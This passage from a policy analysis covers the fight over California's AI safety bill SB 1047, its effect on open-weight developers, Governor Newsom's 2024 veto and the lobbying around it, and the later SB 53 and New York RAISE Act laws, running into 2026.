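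Wiener's reply also did not address the hardest question in such a negligence case, which is whether a developer is liable for a crime that someone else commits with its model. Courts often find that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the link between an earlier careless act and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. The developer of a published model could argue that it owed no duty to prevent an attack by someone who had retrained the model. SB 1047 would have made that argument much harder in a case brought by the attorney general, because it gave developers an explicit duty to take care over derivatives. The standard of care was familiar from existing law, but applying it to copies that others had modified extended the law, or at least settled an open question against developers.

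The duty's geographic reach is also unclear. Fortune (2024) reported Wiener's view that the bill would apply to any business offering services to Californians, wherever it was headquartered. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the text required no connection with California, which would have invited a constitutional challenge.

### What care would have meant for open weights

Brooks identified two duties that he thought no open-weight developer could perform. The first was to protect the model against misuse and unsafe modification. The final text applied this duty to the covered model and to derivatives "controlled by the developer". It probably did not cover published copies, because even an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. The second was to make sure that people could trace a model's actions back to it, which Brooks compared to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers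 write. But the bill required only reasonable care "to the extent reasonably possible", and a developer can do very little about a model running on a stranger's computer.

The general duties were harder to avoid. The developer had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent derivatives from causing a critical harm, whether or not it controlled them. It also could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. The supporters' guide *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* says that developers could open-source any covered model after testing it and making a reasonable determination about the risk. This slightly overstates the freedom the bill gave developers, because the ban on release applied if the risk was in fact unreasonable, even if the developer had reasonably believed otherwise.

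The liability objection is most persuasive when tests are inconclusive about whether a model could give serious help with a critical harm after users remove its safeguards, because the developer has to guess what others might add. If tests showed that the model could not give such help, the developer could have published it with some confidence. If they showed that it could, the bill would probably have prevented open release, which its supporters would have considered a success. Brooks expected a jury to decide what "reasonable" meant, and only at trial. A company that sold access to a model with inconclusive tests could have started cautiously and tightened its safeguards as it learned more, but a company that published the weights would have had to make that judgement once, before release.

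## Newsom's veto and the laws that followed

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Governor Newsom objected mostly to SB 1047's criteria for which models to regulate. He never mentioned open source, published weights or startups' access to advanced models, which were the Alliance's main concerns.

### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered models based on their cost and the amount of computation used to train them, regardless of the risk they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that a law confined to the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". This worry is reasonable, since a model trained only on biological data might help someone design a pathogen even if its training took far fewer than 10^26 operations. But SB 1047 would not have stopped the legislature from regulating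 such models separately, and Newsom did not suggest how to identify them.

When the Alliance called for a veto, it did not mention the threshold, which benefited many of its members. A law that also covered smaller models would have imposed duties on far more open-weight developers, including startups and universities that SB 1047 did not cover.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so in his view it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. His claim overstates the burden, because the bill's tests concerned critical harms, not everyday tasks such as drafting emails. Still, developers would have had to meet most of the bill's requirements before anyone knew how customers would use the model.

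On this point, Newsom's position was closer to IBM's than to the one in the Alliance's two statements. IBM had been asking lawmakers since 2023 to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. But many business groups took the same view, and Newsom did not cite IBM.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that AI needed regulation and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He also rejected the argument that states should leave regulation to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. But he said any law must be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving.

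Newsom's veto message overlaps with the Alliance's objections only on innovation and competitiveness, concerns that nearly every opponent of the bill raised. Newsom began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation that served the public.

### His earlier remark about open source

Newsom had come much closer to the Alliance's position on 17 September, twelve days before the veto, when he spoke at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. According to Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024), he worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and described some of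 the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical".

The Alliance had also warned that the bill would chill innovation, but many others were telling Newsom the same thing. An *Open Letter* asking for a veto predicted that the bill would stifle open-source AI and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment. Its list of signatories was last updated on 16 September, the day before Newsom spoke. Members of Congress had also written to him stressing the likely harm to open-source software, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). In the same article, Mark Surman of Mozilla compared the bill to banning the production of raw materials because they might be used to make something dangerous.

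Newsom did not explain why he left open source out of the veto message. The August amendments had answered part of the open-source objection, which may have made it less useful as a reason for the veto.

### Who else asked for a veto

The closest match to the veto message is the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), a letter of 6 September that 13 other business groups also signed. The Chamber argued that the bill was "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow" because it equated model size with risk, when cheaper and more efficient models could still cause critical harms. It also objected to regulating the technology instead of its uses, and suggested building on standards from the US AI Safety Institute, which Newsom cited as a source of evidence-based guidance.

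Newsom did not accept the Chamber's position that the federal government should lead. He also did not take up the first of its detailed complaints, that liability would prevent developers from open-sourcing large models. So even if he relied on the Chamber's letter, he left out the part that the Alliance would have cared about most.

Many others lobbied him:

- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto on 22 August, before the legislature had even passed the bill. It called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work.
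- SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, followed on 30 August and added a warning about national security.
- NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged that the amendments were made in good faith, but argued that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.
- Several Californian members of Congress publicly urged a veto, including the Democrats Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren and the Republican Jay Obernolte.

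OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024. That figure covers dozens of other policies, so it does not show how much they spent on SB 1047.

There is no comparable evidence for IBM or the Alliance. Neither signed the California Chamber's letter or the coalition letter that the R Street Institute published. Neither appears in the Los Angeles Times' coverage of the decision or in the NPR report that Michigan Public carried as *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*, which names Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and trade groups representing Google and Meta. The best sign that the Alliance's May statement circulated at all is indirect, in that the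 Chamber of Progress reproduced part of it in its campaign material. That group campaigned hard for a veto and released an AI-generated rock song calling for one.

Private conversations may have mattered more than any letter. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this, the decision depends on how persuasive "the last person on the call" was. But he was already wary of overregulating. He had warned against chasing "a shiny object" at a symposium in Berkeley earlier that year, a remark quoted in the California Chamber's letter.

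If anyone persuaded Newsom about open source, it was more likely Fei-Fei Li than the Alliance. She had made the argument publicly in August, and when Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that she would help lead the work on new guardrails. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, noted that Li's AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

### Reactions to the veto

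Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of large companies. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. These criticisms don't necessarily conflict, since a threshold can miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. Wiener made a better point about timing, saying he would have welcomed the criticisms from the governor's office while the legislature could still change the bill.

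Overriding the veto was never likely. It required two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48. According to Covington & Burling, the legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979.

The California Chamber thanked Newsom, and CCIA repeated that the bill would have held developers responsible for unforeseen uses of their technology. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the decision and said, much as Newsom had written, that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data". The computer scientist Andrew Ng was the most jubilant, opening his newsletter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, with "We won!" and writing that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised. IBM does not appear to have commented publicly.

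Supporters disputed how demanding the bill had been. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi described its safeguards as mostly a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. His summary omits the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) thought the bill mostly clarified what negligence law already required, but they accepted that its early versions used unfamiliar language with potentially far-reaching effects on open models.

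### SB 53, the law California adopted instead

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley was a founding member of the AI Alliance, but that alone is little evidence of the Alliance's influence on the group. The Alliance sent comments on the group's draft, as other organisations could.

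The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose how they manage risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent evaluation. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put those recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law had moved far from SB 1047, and KQED reported the signing under the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

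The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53 as described in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote shortly before the bill passed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
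| Safety plan | Required, with a redacted copy published | Required and published, with redactions allowed |
| Full shutdown | Required for copies the developer controlled | Not required |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Required | Required within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
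| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, for employees who handle safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mainly requires a company to explain how it handles catastrophic risks and then do what it said it would. It doesn't specify how safe a model must be. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which SB 1047 did not require. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

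SB 53 dropped most of the SB 1047 provisions that troubled open-weight developers. It does not require them to be able to shut down their models or to prevent strangers from misusing modified copies. A startup with little revenue that trains a very large model only has to publish basic information, such as the model's intended uses, and report serious incidents.

Some uncertainty about modified models remained. The California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet asked the legislature to state that a developer's obligations end when an unaffiliated party substantially modifies its model, and they specifically mentioned open-source models. But the remaining duties are mostly to disclose and report, so this uncertainty matters much less than it did under SB 1047.

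### Did SB 53 meet Newsom's own objections?

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised a year earlier. It replaced the test of a model's cost with a test of its developer's revenue, which is an even less direct measure of the model's risk. It also applies to large models regardless of how people use them. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model, and the California Chamber quoted that passage in its objections.

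SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. But SB 1047 would have let an agency revise the threshold number of operations without waiting for the legislature. The threshold was probably not the deciding factor in Newsom's veto, or at least he found it tolerable once the duties became much lighter.

### BSA, IBM and the Alliance on SB 53

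The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include IBM, opposed SB 53 outright, although it had asked only for amendments to the stricter SB 1047. Its letter of 21 August, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its high-risk uses, as Newsom had said of SB 1047 in his veto message, and pointed out that people also use large models to write emails and invent recipes. This matches IBM's long-standing preference, but BSA also represents Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies, and the letter does not separate their views.

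In September, the legislature dealt with several of the complaints BSA had made about the August text. It dropped the audits planned for 2030, which BSA had called premature because the auditing industry was not yet mature. BSA had also worried that a company would have to report an employee's accidental and harmless access to a model's weights, but the September text counted unauthorised access only if it led to death or injury. BSA's fear that published safety plans would help attackers was weaker from the start, because the bill allowed companies to redact details for security.

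Neither IBM nor the AI Alliance is on the committee's lists of registered supporters and opponents, so the public position closest to IBM's is that of BSA, a trade group with about 40 members. BSA did not raise open source.

### The Alliance's letter on New York's RAISE Act

The Alliance took a much clearer position in New York. The RAISE Act required the largest developers to write safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, it also prohibited releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and in this respect it was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

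The AI Alliance wrote to the legislature's leaders on 10 June, shortly before the vote. It repeated its 2024 argument that startups would lose the open models they depend on, and said this might happen if developers wrote licences that prohibited New York companies from using their models. It also explained that by infeasibility it meant that the original developer of an open model cannot prevent misuse, because the people who deploy the model control how it is used.

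The complaint about liability did not describe the bill very accurately. The Alliance wrote that developers would be liable for "scenarios they cannot prevent", but earlier in the same letter it objected that the limits on a developer's responsibility depended on whether the developer could reasonably foresee and prevent the harm. A developer that could not have prevented an attack therefore had a defence. The Alliance would have had a stronger case if it had argued that the difficulty for open-weight developers was that a court might decide they could have prevented an attack by not publishing the weights.

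The Alliance also predicted "a de facto ban on the release of large open source models". The bill prohibited only releases that posed an unreasonable risk, so this would have been true only if large open models generally posed such a risk or if developers withheld them for fear of penalties. The Alliance offered no evidence for either.

The Alliance made a new argument about the threshold, calling the number of operations arbitrary and "a bad proxy for actual risk" because smaller models were already competing with the largest ones. Newsom had said much the same in his veto message more than eight months earlier, so he cannot have taken the point from the Alliance's letter. The point is sound, but it is a reason to replace the threshold, and a replacement based on risk could have covered more open models. As models became more efficient, a fixed number of operations would have left a growing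 share of them unregulated.

The Alliance also opposed the transparency requirements, dismissing the safety protocol as "layers of busy work". Any company can write and publish its safety procedures, so the Alliance's objections went beyond duties that are especially hard for open-weight developers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law drops the ban on risky releases, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and the threshold of 10^26 operations. The amendments removed the provision that best supported the Alliance's prediction of a ban, though Hochul's wish to match California's law explains the removal at least as well as the Alliance's letter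 does.

### Developments in 2026

Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed independent auditing, which SB 53 had left out. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. SB 813 originally would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Such a defence could help a developer unsure whether publishing its weights counts as reasonable care, if the defence still applied after others had modified the model.

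Open-source companies have also objected to another California law, the AI Transparency Act. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs asked for changes to a proposal that would make developers revoke the licences of users who fail to meet certain obligations. Open-source licences are normally irrevocable, so that people can build on shared code without fear of losing it. The complaint is narrower than the Alliance's complaint about SB 1047 and easier for lawmakers to act on, because the companies identified the clause and explained how it conflicts with open-source licences.

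Meanwhile, the federal government has tried to limit state regulation. An executive order of December 2025 directed White House officials to draft recommendations for a national AI policy that would override conflicting state laws (National Governors Association, 2026). The White House published them on 20 March 2026, but they did not change the law because only Congress could adopt them (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the plan would override state laws on AI developers' liability but could fail for lack of consensus. SB 53 imposes few liabilities beyond penalties for failing to disclose or report, so whether it would survive such a federal law depends on that law's wording.

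The Business Software Alliance (2026) proposed a more limited approach in January, under which Congress would override state laws only on issues where it had set a national standard. A federal law about deepfakes, for example, would leave SB 53 in place.

In *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (Krishna, 2026), issued in IBM's own name in June 2026, the company's chief executive welcomed a federal order on AI and cybersecurity and called for protecting the open-source software that society depends on. The statement concerned the security of existing software, not whether states should regulate developers who publish large models.
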